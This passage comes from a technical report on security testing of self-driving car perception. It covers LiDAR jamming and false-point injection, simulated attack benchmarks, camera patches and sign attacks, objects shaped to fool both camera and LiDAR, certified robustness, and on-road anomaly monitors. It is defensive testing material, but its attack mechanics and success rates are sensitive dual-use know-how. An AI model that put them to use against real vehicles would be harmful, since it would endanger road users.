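In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 m away, jamming spoiled every measurement without the defence, but 73% were correct with it. If the losses were spread evenly, a child at 50 m who would normally be covered by 43 points would still have about 31, or 73%, far more than the 5% that may be enough for a detection.

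However, Nonaka and colleagues only imitated the finished defence, by scanning the scene twice at different laser strengths and applying the strength check to the recordings afterwards. They have yet to show that the chip can check each pulse pair as it arrives. They tested only ordinary jamming, and note that an attacker who relayed the LiDAR's own pulses would need a different defence. The prototype detected, at up to 50 m, targets that reflect 10% of the light, which only just reaches the first-detection distance in the specimen requirement.

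*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to recover the real echoes from a jammed LiDAR's signal. A LiDAR records how the returning light varies over time, picks a peak and normally discards the rest, but the network uses the whole recording. Many LiDARs also measure several directions at once. An attacker's beam covers all the receivers, so the same false pulses appear in each, while the real echoes differ because each laser beam hits a different point.

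In simulated attacks on nuScenes data, the network restored 68% of the points to within 0.5 m when given one direction at a time and 86% when given five. Simply subtracting the average of the five recordings restored 38%.

The team then attacked a real LiDAR that they had developed with a manufacturer. After reconstruction, a detector found 92% of the hidden vehicles in stationary tests and 73% in driving tests at up to 30.5 km/h. The network had been trained only on simulated attacks, so these results are good evidence that the method works outside simulation. They cover vehicles up to 59 m away but not pedestrians, who produce fewer points, and the driving tests have no attack-free baseline. The method also needs the raw light recordings, so a carmaker cannot add it to a LiDAR that outputs only points.

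Continuous-wave LiDAR avoids simple false pulses by design, but Nonaka and colleagues still regard its cost as a barrier for cars.

### ATLAS: nine detectors under simulated attack

Road tests can cover only a few sensors and detectors. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) instead added simulated attacks to recorded drives, so they could compare nine detectors on the same data. They made 12 attacked versions of each of 195 sequences from the Waymo Open Dataset, each about 20 seconds long, for a total of more than 460,000 point clouds. Each version alternates between 32 frames (about 3.2 seconds) without an attack and 32 with one.

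To inject a false vehicle, they copied the LiDAR points of a real vehicle from one recording into another, placing them 15 to 20 m ahead of the car and up to 3 m to either side of its forward axis. The software removed any points that the false vehicle or a real object would hide. The false vehicle had 100 to 200 points in the easy versions, 300 to 500 in the medium ones and 500 to 1,000 in the hard ones. It moved with the car in half the versions and stayed in a fixed position on the road in the other half.

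To simulate a removal attack, the software deleted points in a sector 10° to 60° wide, centred on a real vehicle. The share of points it deleted came from Sato and colleagues' measurements on the AT128. Because their equipment sometimes failed, the software triggered the attack with a probability that depended on the target's distance.

The table gives the results for the hardest fixed-position injection and two removal widths. A success rate of 0.32 means the attack worked on 32% of its targets.

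| Detector | mAP, no attack | mAP, injection | Injection success | Removal success, 20° | Removal success, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 65.7 | 65.2 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| PHiM | 68.7 | 68.1 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CenterFormer | 69.9 | 68.7 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| DSVT | 74.0 | 71.8 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LoGoNet (with cameras) | 68.6 | 67.9 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| CenterPoint-4f (4 frames) | 69.1 | 68.8 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
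| MSF-4f (4 frames) | 74.7 | 74.5 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| MSF-8f (8 frames) | 74.4 | 74.1 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| PTT (32 frames) | 74.9 | 74.9 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Injection barely changed the mAP. MSF-8f reported the false vehicle more than half the time, yet its mAP fell by only 0.3 points, because one false box per frame has little effect among many correct ones. If a detector reports 50 boxes and 40 are correct, its precision is 80%, and one more false box reduces it to 78%. But that box may be directly ahead of the car, and a tester who relied on mAP would miss the problem.

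Raising the confidence threshold would not remove all these false vehicles. For most detectors, at least a fifth of them had a confidence above 0.7.

#### Better detectors and missing points

The removal results show unusually clearly how much detection depends on the sensor and how much on the algorithm. At 20°, the simulated attack deleted every point in the sector whenever it fired, and even the best detectors lost almost every target. At 60°, about a tenth of the points remained, and the attack succeeded against CenterPoint 77% of the time but against PTT only 50%. A better algorithm can use a few remaining points, but it hardly helped when there were none. The widest attack was therefore not the most dangerous, and a tester should report the width that does the most damage.

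Longer memory helped less than might be expected. PTT uses 32 frames of earlier detections but depends mainly on the current frame. In the 40° removal test, the attack's success rate against PTT dropped from about 0.85 to 0.10 after a single clean frame, even though all the earlier frames in its memory came from the attack. This dependence on the current frame helps PTT recover quickly after an attack, but it also lets a new attack hide a vehicle quickly.

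#### Why stronger detectors accept false vehicles

Zhang, Panse and colleagues conclude that detectors with higher normal accuracy resist removal attacks better but are more vulnerable to injection. The pattern may have more to do with using several frames than with accuracy. Injection succeeded 37% of the time against DSVT, a single-frame detector with an mAP of 74.0, and 45% of the time against CenterPoint-4f, a multi-frame detector with a lower mAP of 69.1. The four multi-frame results are not independent evidence, however, because MSF and PTT start from CenterPoint-4f's detections.

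The team suspects that a common training method makes detectors more vulnerable to injection attacks. To give a detector more examples, developers copy the points of labelled objects from one scene and paste them into others, sometimes where a real LiDAR could not have recorded them. An injection attack similarly adds false points to a scene, so a detector that has learned to find pasted vehicles may also accept injected ones.

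The evidence for the training explanation is indirect. Zhang, Panse and colleagues added a memory module to PHiM that compares new points with the space it expects to be occupied. The module made removal attacks slightly less successful, but in five of six tests it made injection attacks more successful, by about 3 percentage points on average. Because memory alone did not solve the problem, they take this result as support for the training explanation. A more direct test would train the same detector with and without pasted objects and attack both versions.

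#### What the scores leave out

ATLAS uses the strict 70% overlap rule for vehicles. If a detector places a real 4.5 m car 80 cm too far forward, ATLAS counts the car as hidden, even though the driving system would probably still brake for it. Under the same rule, ATLAS also counts an injection as failed if the detector reports the false car but slightly misplaces its box. The scores may therefore overstate the danger of removal attacks and understate that of injection attacks.

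Zhang, Panse and colleagues also note that they have not validated the results with real spoofing hardware, so the ranking of detectors could change under a physical attack. In their injection tests, they assume that an attacker can spoof the detailed shape of a vehicle, which Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues could do only on the VLP-16. For a car whose LiDAR randomizes its timing, the removal column is more relevant, and the multi-frame detectors do better there.

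LoGoNet, the only detector in the comparison that uses cameras, did about as well as the single-frame LiDAR detectors. The camera images were undamaged and showed no false vehicle, but LoGoNet mainly uses images to refine what the LiDAR detects and does not check whether the two agree.

### Mirrors, electromagnetic interference and false positions

A mirror can cause false LiDAR readings without any electronics. It deflects the pulse, and the echo returns by the same route. If a mirror 10 m ahead deflects the beam towards a wall 5 m to the side, the LiDAR records a point 15 m straight ahead. The mirror may leave no points, and the reflected scene appears behind it. Fingerprinting cannot help because the light comes from the LiDAR itself. Shop windows and polished tankers can have the same effect by accident, so a carmaker should test its LiDAR with reflective surfaces even if it considers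 an attack unlikely.

Electromagnetic interference affects the LiDAR's circuits rather than its light. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested five commercial LiDARs and produced four effects: distance errors of up to 10 cm, missing points, false points and a complete shutdown. They injected more than 16,000 false points on the VLP-16. They could hide an object from 5 m away, much closer than in the laser attacks on the road. A 10 cm error hardly matters for braking, and a shutdown is easy for the car to notice, although the LiDAR needed a manual restart. Missing and false points are more dangerous because the sensor may appear to be working normally. Shielding can reduce the interference, but the LiDARs on sale already have some, so passing the usual electromagnetic tests is not enough.

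LiDAR attacks can also make a car miscalculate its own position. Many systems compare each scan with earlier scans or a map to calculate how far the car has moved. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes an attack that adds false points to disrupt this comparison. The car may then measure the distance to every real object correctly but misjudge its place in the lane. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has only 0.8 m to spare on each side. The proposed defence compares the LiDAR's result with the movement measured by inertial sensors (accelerometers and gyroscopes). It suppressed sudden position errors, but its settings are hard to choose for an unfamiliar route. The attack depends on a known scan pattern, so timing randomization should also limit it.

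### A test plan and pass criteria

A carmaker can test against the roadside attacker in the specimen requirement in four steps:

1. A specialist laboratory attacks every LiDAR model on the car, running the software that it will have on the road. It records the resulting point clouds, including those from attacks adapted to that model.
2. Engineers apply the recorded effects to normal drives and run them through the finished detector and tracker. They include pedestrians and cyclists, because ATLAS attacked only vehicles.
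3. They repeat the attacks in a closed-loop simulator, varying when each attack starts and how long it lasts.
4. They repeat the worst cases on a closed track with a dummy pedestrian and the driving software in control, raising the speed in stages to 60 km/h.

Each step also needs matching runs without an attack, as the AT128 results show.

The pedestrian's distance when the attack starts determines how long the car has to respond. On a wet road, a car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 35 m to brake at 4 m/s². If jamming starts when an undetected pedestrian is 100 m away, the car has 3.9 seconds before it must brake. If jamming starts at 50 m, just as the car would first have detected her, it has 0.9 seconds. At 30 m the car should already be tracking her and braking, so starting the attack there tests whether it keeps braking when the LiDAR points from her disappear.

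The limits in the table are illustrative, like those in the specimen requirement.

| Test | Conditions | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR alone, injection | Every LiDAR model, at several distances | The production detector reports no false object in the car's path for five scans in a row |
| LiDAR alone, removal | Pedestrian dummy at 50 m, sectors 10° to 60° wide | The detector still finds the dummy, or the system reports a fault within 0.5 s |
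| Recorded drives | Worst measured effect for each kind of road user | No run of misses long enough to prevent the car from stopping, unless the system reports a fault in time |
| Track, hidden pedestrian | Wet road, 60 km/h, attack starting at 100, 50 and 30 m | The car does not touch the dummy in any of 59 runs for each starting distance |
| Track, false object | 60 km/h, strongest injection found in the laboratory | The car never brakes harder than 3 m/s² in 59 runs |
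| Interference and mirrors | Each LiDAR at several angles, and reflective surfaces beside and ahead of the car | No collision or hard braking; after a LiDAR shutdown, the car reaches a safe stop using its other sensors |
| Position | False points on a straight road with few landmarks | The car stays in its lane or stops |

If the car passes all 59 runs, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time under those conditions. That is a weak guarantee because an attacker can try again with the next car, so the carmaker should find and fix the cause of every failure instead of accepting a small failure rate. The carmaker should also repeat the laboratory tests whenever it changes the LiDAR's internal software or researchers publish a stronger attack.

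## Testing against attacks on cameras and on several sensors at once

An attacker may need only a printer to fool a camera, whereas hiding a pedestrian from a LiDAR from the roadside takes a laser and electronics that can follow the scan. In *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception and found that attacks requiring no inside knowledge of the target were largely confined to cameras. Their table lists 17 studies of cameras, 17 of LiDAR, seven of radar and seven of fused systems.

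### How attackers mislead a camera

| Attack | Principle | Possible effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered sign | Stickers or paint change the colours and edges that the network relies on | The car misreads or misses the sign | A map may contradict the camera |
| Printed patch | A computed pattern sits on a vehicle, an object or the road | An object disappears, changes label or appears to move; lane or distance estimates go wrong | The view changes as the car approaches |
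| Projected image | Light adds a false picture to a real surface | False objects, misread signs, slower processing | Daylight washes it out |
| Blinding or coloured light | A lamp or laser saturates or distorts part of the image | Missed objects, misread traffic lights | The light has to reach the lens |

Because a printed pattern stays the same while the car's view of it changes, designers optimise the pattern over many simulated distances and angles. The camera's resolution also limits how much of the pattern's detail it records. At 50 m, a patch 50 cm wide covers about 10 pixels across in the SMIRK camera described earlier, too few to show fine detail. A camera with 3,840 pixels across 60° records the same patch with about 37 pixels. Higher resolution allows earlier detection of pedestrians, but may also let a patch take effect sooner.

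How well a projection attack works depends on the surrounding light. A projector that spreads 3,000 lumens over two square metres adds 1,500 lux, which is only 1.5% of direct sunlight (about 100,000 lux) but 100 times the light on a street lit at 15 lux. An attacker can also project in short bursts, and Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that does this to evade anomaly detection software. Infrared light, which people nearby cannot see, can affect a camera whose filter lets some of it through, and sound can blur the image.

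### Hiding signs from four commercial cars

Researchers have tested most of these attacks on academic networks. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried them on four commercially available car models from leading US brands, which they kept anonymous.

Wang, Xie and colleagues chose three published attacks that hide a sign from the camera, the only ones whose developers had shown that they could work on a real sign without access to the target network. The team computed the attack patterns on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and put the patterns in front of the cars. An attack failed if the car displayed the correct sign.

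Wang, Xie and colleagues found that some attacks worked every time against a particular sign function on a particular car, but that this success did not generally extend to other car models and signs. The overall success rate was therefore much lower than they had expected. One of the three attacks had been reported to work on a commercial car, but it did not work as well on the other cars.

A low average should not reassure the maker of the vulnerable car, because all its customers have the same software. The result shows that a maker cannot infer its own risk from an attack on a public network or a competitor's car, so it has to test each model and repeat the test when the software changes. The test also measured only what the car displayed, not what it did.

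### Why remembering a sign changes the odds

One likely reason for the low success rate is that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly store a detected sign's type and location until the car has finished responding to it. In their conference slides, Wang, Xie and colleagues illustrate this by showing a stop sign for one second, hiding it and waiting a minute.

If a car remembers the signs it detects, an attack that hides a sign has to work throughout the approach, because the car needs only one clear view to store the sign. An attack that creates a false sign has to work only once. Suppose each attack works in every frame during one half of the approach and in none during the other half. Both have an average success rate of 50%, but only the attack that creates a false sign succeeds against the whole car.

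The team divides the approach into stretches of length v · t, where v is the car's speed and t is the shortest time it needs to store a sign. If the attack's chances of success in the n stretches are p₁ to pₙ, and each stretch is independent of the others, then

P(hide) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

P(appear) = 1 − (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · … · (1 − pₙ)

At 60 km/h, with t assumed to be 0.3 s, each stretch is 5 m long, so a car has ten chances to detect a sign visible for 50 m. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time in each stretch succeeds overall 35% of the time, while an appearing attack that works 10% of the time in each stretch succeeds overall 65% of the time. Real results probably lie between these figures and the single-stretch rates, since a pattern that fools the network at 40 m will often fool it at 35 m.

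When the team rescored earlier attacks in this way, the success rate of attacks with full access to the network fell from about 56% to about 7%. Attacks that hide objects succeeded about 13% of the time when transferred from another network. One design feature that had seemed to add more than 20 percentage points added about 1.

A system that remembers signs also remembers false ones. Attackers therefore have reason to concentrate on appearing attacks, which make the system detect a sign that isn't there. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe one that uses patterns that look harmless to people in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. A carmaker should test false signs separately and check what the car does when a remembered sign conflicts with its map.

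The same memory would not protect pedestrians as well, because they move. A car can safely remember a stop sign's position from a minute ago, but a tracker has to drop a person it has not detected for a while, and it usually needs several detections before it reports one. If an attack hides an object in 95% of frames, independently each time, the chance of detecting it in all of the next five frames is about 3 in 10 million.

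### One object that hides from both sensors

Fusion is meant to defend against attacks by forcing an attacker to fool each sensor separately. If a sticker fools the camera in 30% of attempts and a laser independently fools the LiDAR in 30%, both succeed in only 9% of attempts. The attacker also has to synchronise the two attacks. Stickers hardly affect a LiDAR because they change an object's colour but not its shape.

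An object's shape affects both LiDAR and cameras, because it determines where the laser pulses land and how light and shadow fall in the image. If someone designs an object whose shape fools both detectors, the two failures have a common cause, so multiplying the attack success rates for each detector does not give the probability of fooling both.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) demonstrated an attack on both sensors at once in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. They started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, whose surface points their software could move by up to 2 cm in each direction. The software simulated the resulting camera image and LiDAR points together and searched for a shape that both detectors would miss. The team had full access to the detectors' neural networks, which came from two versions of Apollo and from Autoware.

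| Test | Ordinary object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
| Cone or bench added to 100 KITTI scenes | Detected in all | Missed by both detectors in all |
| Child's toy car added to 100 KITTI scenes | Detected in all | Missed by both in 91% to 97%, depending on the detectors |
| Printed 75 cm cube, LiDAR on a real car | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Detected in 1 of 108 frames |
| Miniature printed cone, real camera and LiDAR | Detected in 19 of 20 positions | Detected in 2 of 20 positions |
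| Apollo driving towards a cone in a simulator | No collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

In the KITTI scenes, the team counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object. No rule for combining two separate lists of detections can recover an object that is on neither list, so these results apply even to a car that brakes when either sensor detects something.

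The object's position made little difference. The scenes in the table place it 7 m ahead, which Cao, Wang and colleagues give as the braking distance at 25 mph. With a half-second reaction and firm braking, a car at that speed needs about 16 m to stop, so the object must also stay hidden at longer distances. In a separate simulated test at 5 to 35 m, the cone stayed hidden more than 95% of the time on average.

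Random dents of about the same average size hid the cone from both detectors in 8% of scenes, compared with 100% for the computed shape, so most of the effect comes from computing the shape. But 8% is high for random damage, and road cones do get dented. Carmakers should include dented cones in their ordinary tests.

The physical evidence is weaker than the simulated evidence. The full-size test used a cube and an older Apollo network, and it covered only the LiDAR because the team lost access to the car. The miniature test used a cone that represented a full-size one only 3 to 3.5 m away. The attack worked about 75% of the time on combinations of networks other than the one it was computed for, but all of these came from the same small group. The study makes it very likely that one object could go undetected by both sensors of that generation, but it does not show how often a full-size object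 would cause a real car to crash.

### Fused networks and the weaker sensor

Apollo and Autoware ran separate detectors and combined the results. When a network instead merges camera and LiDAR features before detecting objects, an attacker may not have to fool both sensors equally. Tu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, placed an adversarial object on a vehicle and computed its effect on the image and the LiDAR points together. The same object could hide different vehicles from detectors that fuse the two sensors' data.

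Tu and colleagues found that corrupted image features caused most of the successful attacks. In networks that project image features into 3D space, as bird's-eye-view fusion does, the object could create false detections far from its actual position. This agrees with the patch tests by Cheng and colleagues, in which correct LiDAR data did little to protect a target. Adversarial training combined with a step that cleans up the features made the networks significantly more robust. Both results are early, and Khan, Islam and Hasan list no real-world test conditions for the attack.

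An attacker can also design a LiDAR attack to match the camera image. An image shows an object's direction more precisely than its distance, so false LiDAR points placed farther along the same line of sight still match the image. Khan, Islam and Hasan describe an attack of this kind by Hallyburton and colleagues, which is harder to detect because the data from the two sensors appear consistent. A check that compares only labels and positions in the image would miss it. A better check would also compare the LiDAR distance with the object's size in the image and with its earlier track.

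Adding radar makes an attack harder but not impossible. The same survey describes an object by Zhu and colleagues that interferes with LiDAR, cameras and radar at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues warn against relying on a separate emergency-braking system, citing a test in which such systems on popular cars failed to avoid a crash 60% of the time.

Only three of the survey's 48 studies, those by Tu, Cao, Zhu and their colleagues, attack the camera and LiDAR together. Cheng and colleagues used more modern detectors but altered only the images. The survey itself demonstrates an attack that combines an infrared laser with LiDAR spoofing to create a false object, but only in a digital simulation. The high success rates from 2021 therefore cannot be applied to a 2026 detector. A newer network may have learned to recognise odd shapes, or it may have the dependence on images that Tu and colleagues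 found.

According to the survey, 16 of the 48 studies propose fusion as a defence, often without evidence that it would stop the attack in question. A carmaker that cites fusion as its protection should run the joint test itself. It can compute the object using its own networks, print it at full size and drive a car towards it with the complete driving software in control.

### From a false image to a crash

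A successful attack on a detector can still fail later in the system. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers and drew a graph for each attack, showing the errors it causes and the conditions under which each error leads to the next. A patch on the back of a stopped van might pass through these stages:

1. The camera network misses the van in most frames.
2. Fusion accepts the miss, because the car has only cameras or gives them priority.
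3. The tracker receives too few detections to keep or start a track.
4. The planner, with no van on its list, keeps the car's speed.
5. The car hits the van, provided that the error lasts until the car is close.

On a car with LiDAR, the attack will often fail at the second step. Distance and motion can stop it at the first step, because the patch has to work from a moving viewpoint. Zhang and colleagues treat an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames as only intermittently effective. During such an attack, a tracker may help the attacker by filling in frames where a false object is missing, or help the car by filling in frames where a real object it was already following goes undetected.

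| Attack | Condition for reaching the steering or brakes | Where it otherwise ends |
|---|---|---|
| Patch that creates or hides an object | The car relies on cameras alone | Fusion |
| Altered sign | The car has no map data for the sign, and the sign matters at that moment | Map check or planning |
| Patch that shifts an object's box | The car relies on cameras alone, and the shift continues over several frames | Fusion or tracking |
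| Projection that slows processing | Darkness, and a camera that dominates fusion | Camera or fusion |
| Laser that hides an object from LiDAR | LiDAR dominates fusion | Fusion |
| Shaped object that hides from camera and LiDAR | The object stays hidden until the car is close | Detection, if one sensor recovers in time |

Adding LiDAR to a camera does not protect a car against an object shaped to fool both sensors, or against an altered sign, which the car reads with its camera. But misreading a sign may not change how the car drives. For example, a false 30 mph sign may have no effect if traffic is moving at 20 mph.

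Later stages can also make an error worse. It is hard to use a laser to create a false vehicle directly in front of a car, but easier to create a moving one farther away. The prediction software may calculate that this false vehicle is about to cut in, and the planner then brakes hard to avoid a collision that would not happen. Tests that use only false objects close to the car would miss this kind of attack.

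The graphs record expert judgement. Two researchers drew each one independently and settled their differences, and 15 others gave feedback. The graphs show which conditions to test, but not how likely an attack is to pass each stage. Zhang and colleagues also left out end-to-end driving policies, which may have no separate tracker or planner to stop an error.

*Cyberattack Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems* (2025) tested one such policy in CARLA. The attacker, who had access to the sensor data inside the car, replaced 80% of the camera's pixels with black or white. In one run the car wove across lanes but finished its route. In another it alternated between accelerating and full braking, then crashed into a fence. The policy did not use LiDAR data, so the experiment did not test fusion, but the different outcomes show why a tester should repeat each attack on several routes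 before calling it harmless.

### What a certificate guarantees

Attack tests can only show that a system withstood the attacks that were tried. Certified robustness goes further by providing a certificate, a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the system's output for a particular input.

Randomized smoothing is a common way to certify large networks. The software makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the majority answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network gives the same answer with probability at least p, then the majority answer cannot change under any perturbation shorter than

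R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(p) equals 2.33 when p is 99%. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared changes.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.25, which is heavy noise, then R is 0.58. When a change of that size is spread evenly over the 4.3 million values in a 1600 by 900 colour image, each value changes by about 0.07 of a colour level on a scale of 0 to 255. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of size 1.73, so the guarantee does not cover even that, let alone a patch.

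For a network that takes both camera and LiDAR data, the two perturbations share one limit:

‖δ_C‖² / σ_C² + ‖δ_L‖² / σ_L² < Φ⁻¹(p)²

Here δ_C is the change to the image, δ_L is the change to the LiDAR points, and σ_C and σ_L are the noise levels for each. If σ_L is 10 cm and the image is unchanged, the guarantee covers movements of the LiDAR points with a combined length of up to 23 cm. The coarser LiDAR from the requirement section would place about 200 points on a cone 7 m away. Moving each point by 3 cm, roughly as far as Cao, Wang and colleagues moved the cone's surface, gives a combined length of about 43 cm. The guarantee therefore wouldn't cover their cone, even without counting its effect on the image. It doesn't cover jamming either, because jamming deletes points.

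Other certificates suit patches better. The software can cut an image into 100 strips, classify each separately and count the votes. If a patch of a given size can touch at most 12 strips, it can change at most 12 votes. A result of 70 votes to 30 would then become 58 to 42 at worst, so the patch cannot change the answer. This method reduces accuracy, because a narrow strip may show too little of a distant pedestrian for the network to recognise her. Voting on groups of LiDAR points has the same problem when a pedestrian has only 28 points.

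Smoothing also takes a lot of computing. To be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99%, the software needs 688 noisy copies that all give the same answer. At 50 ms per copy, that takes 34 seconds on one processor, but the next LiDAR scan arrives in 0.1 s. With 100 copies, the guaranteed limit shrinks by about a third. The carmaker cannot avoid this by doing the calculation only in the laboratory, because the guarantee applies to the majority vote, which the car would have to use on the road.

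The separate LiDAR-only detector suggested earlier gives a simpler guarantee, which needs no statistics and holds for any change to the camera image. The guarantee does not cover an object that also changes the LiDAR points.

### The attacker's burden in each design

| Design | To hide an obstacle | To create a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | Fool the camera network with a pattern or light | The same |
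| LiDAR-led | Jam the LiDAR, which takes equipment and knowledge of its timing, or shape an object | Difficult with a laser on recent pulsed LiDARs |
| Separate detectors, braking on either | One object that fools both, or two synchronised attacks | Fool whichever sensor is easier |
| Separate detectors, braking only on both | Fool whichever sensor is easier | Fool both |
| One network that merges features | Sometimes the image alone is enough | Sometimes the image alone is enough |

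Extra cameras do not add much protection to the setup in the first row if they all feed the same network and can all see the same patch. A LiDAR adds more, because the attacker must then change the object's shape or bring a laser. How much it helps depends on the fusion algorithm. The setup in the last row can be nearly as easy to attack as the one in the first, even though its sensors are more expensive.

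Whether the attacker has to be present also matters. Someone has to aim a laser at each passing car, but a printed patch or a shaped cone works unattended. If 100 robotaxis a day use a street and an object there fools one in 50, it causes about two failures a day until someone removes it. The success rate a carmaker can tolerate is therefore much lower for an object left in the road than for an attack that needs an operator. Robotaxi companies can reduce the risk by having each car report unexplained hard braking or near misses, then routing the rest of the fleet around that spot until someone inspects it.

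## Detecting bad sensor data on the road and responding to it

No test plan can cover all the mud, fog and new attacks that a car will meet. The car therefore needs to detect when its sensor data is no longer good enough, which is called degradation detection, and respond safely. Alarms about glare and dirt are often right because these problems are common, but attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm about one will be false.

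### Self-tests and image quality

The simplest checks monitor the sensor itself. A sensor can number each frame and report its temperature and supply voltage, and a LiDAR can also report its laser power and scanning speed. These readings reveal a dead sensor at once, but not a camera that repeats one picture with new frame numbers. Software can catch this by looking for exact repeats, since random variation in the light makes every real daylight image different.

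Self-tests miss nearly all attacks that use light or printed patterns, because the hardware is working normally. A self-test would catch a LiDAR shutdown caused by electromagnetic interference, but not missing or false points caused by it.

Other checks measure the quality of the data. Software can count saturated pixels, find regions that stay blurred while the scene moves past, and compare the number of LiDAR points on the road with the number it expects. It can also estimate fog from contrast, which falls by a factor of e^(−αd) over a distance d. Two similar lane markings at distances d₁ and d₂ then have contrasts in the ratio

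C₂ / C₁ = e^(−α(d₂ − d₁))

If a marking at 30 m has 37% of the contrast of one at 10 m, α is 0.05 per metre and the visibility, 3/α, is 60 m. The car can then slow down to suit that visibility. Worn paint affects this calculation much as fog does, so the software has to average over many markings.

Street tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues showed that a poor image does not always lead to poor driving. Quality estimates can also miss damage that causes errors. Tao and colleagues tested a colour shift that barely raised their network's estimated uncertainty, yet a red tint was enough to make Apollo misread traffic lights. A carmaker should therefore set the alarm threshold by how often the detector fails at each quality level, not by how bad the image looks to a person.

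SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system, uses a second network to check whether an image resembles its training data, and does not brake if the image is too unusual. This is a reasonable way to avoid false braking when an attentive driver is in charge, but it would be dangerous in a driverless car because the unusual object may be a person in a costume.

### Agreement between sensors

A car can check one sensor against another, but ordinary detectors disagree too often for a simple comparison to work. In the nuScenes counts by Cao, Jaber and colleagues, the camera and LiDAR detectors agreed on fewer than half of the pedestrians that at least one of them found, so an alarm at every disagreement would sound almost constantly on a busy street.

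A practical monitor compares the camera and LiDAR only on objects that both should detect easily, such as a pedestrian in full view at 20 m, and acts only after their outputs have differed for a while. At 60 km/h, the car travels 17 m during a one-second wait.

The monitor can also compare measurements of the same object. It raises an alarm if two distance estimates differ by more than k times their combined standard deviation:

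|x₁ − x₂| > k · √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Suppose two estimates of a pedestrian's position have errors with standard deviations of 1 m and 2 m, which combine to 2.2 m. An alarm goes off when the estimates differ by more than k times this combined value. If the errors follow a normal distribution and k is 3, chance alone sets off the alarm in 0.27% of comparisons, or 97 times an hour at ten comparisons a second. Reducing this to one false alarm in 1,000 hours requires a k of about 5.6, so the estimates would have to differ by about 12 m to set off the alarm. An attacker could then move the pedestrian's apparent position by 10 m and usually escape notice.

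Averaging ten comparisons would add a second's delay but reduce the threshold to about 4 m if the errors are independent. Extreme values are more common in real errors than in a normal distribution, so the threshold would have to be larger.

Comparing data from different sensors detects many attacks that target only one of them. It does not detect the cone that Cao, Wang and colleagues designed, and it can miss false LiDAR points placed along the camera's line of sight.

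Altered timestamps need a different comparison, because each sensor's data are correct for some moment. Shahriar and colleagues built a monitor, AION, that compares how the camera and LiDAR data change over time. They report an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 to 0.98, which is the chance that the monitor rates a randomly chosen attacked sample as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. This score averages over all alarm thresholds, including ones that would set off an alarm every few seconds, so even 0.98 does not show that the monitor could run for 1,000 hours without a false alarm.

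### Consistency over time and shadows

People and cars don't vanish from open road or jump 10 m sideways between scans. A monitor can therefore raise an alarm when a tracked object disappears with nothing nearby to hide it, or when it moves faster than its type allows. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* combines this kind of check on each object's motion with a check against the raw LiDAR data.

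If jamming starts when a pedestrian is 30 m away and the car is already tracking her, a monitor that compares current and earlier detections can treat her disappearance as suspicious. If jamming starts at 100 m, before the car has detected her, the monitor has no earlier position to compare. An attacker can also make a false car appear far ahead and approach at a believable speed. Remembering earlier detections can help the attacker, as it did in most of the ATLAS injection tests of a memory module.

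Physical plausibility is a stricter test of false objects. A laser pulse stops at the first solid surface it meets, so a real car leaves an area behind it with no LiDAR points. For a sensor at height H and an object of height h at distance d, this shadow extends along flat ground for

L = d · h / (H − h)

A car 1.5 m tall casts a shadow 45 m long when it is 15 m from a LiDAR mounted 2 m above the road. At that distance, the coarser LiDAR from the requirement section would place about 490 points on the back of a car 1.8 m wide. If an attacker fakes only 200 of them, the other 290 or so pulses pass through the fake car and return echoes from the road or objects behind it.

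*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* tested a defence based on this idea, called CARLO, which looks for laser pulses that have passed through a detected vehicle. The paper's attack succeeded about 80% of the time on average without CARLO and 5.5% of the time with it. Those attacks used about 200 points, but later equipment injected more than 6,000 chosen points on the VLP-16, enough to fill in the whole car. The false vehicles in ATLAS would also pass CARLO's check, because the software removed every real point that they would have hidden.

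The reverse check looks for a shadow with no detected object in front of it. If a stretch of road has no LiDAR points, a hidden object, such as a pedestrian, may be standing between it and the sensor. But a wet road can leave similar gaps by reflecting laser pulses away from the sensor.

| Check | Problems it can catch | Attacks that pass it | Ordinary causes of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-test | Dead sensor, exact repeat of an old frame | Patches, altered signs, most laser attacks | Brief voltage dips |
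| Data quality | Fog, dirt, glare, heavy jamming | Patches, shaped objects, dense false cars | Tunnels, plain walls, dark roads |
| Agreement between sensors | Many attacks on one sensor, a knocked mount | Objects that fool both sensors, false points along the camera's line of sight | Small, distant or partly hidden objects |
| Consistency over time | Objects that vanish or jump | Attacks that begin before the first detection, false objects that move smoothly | People stepping behind parked cars |
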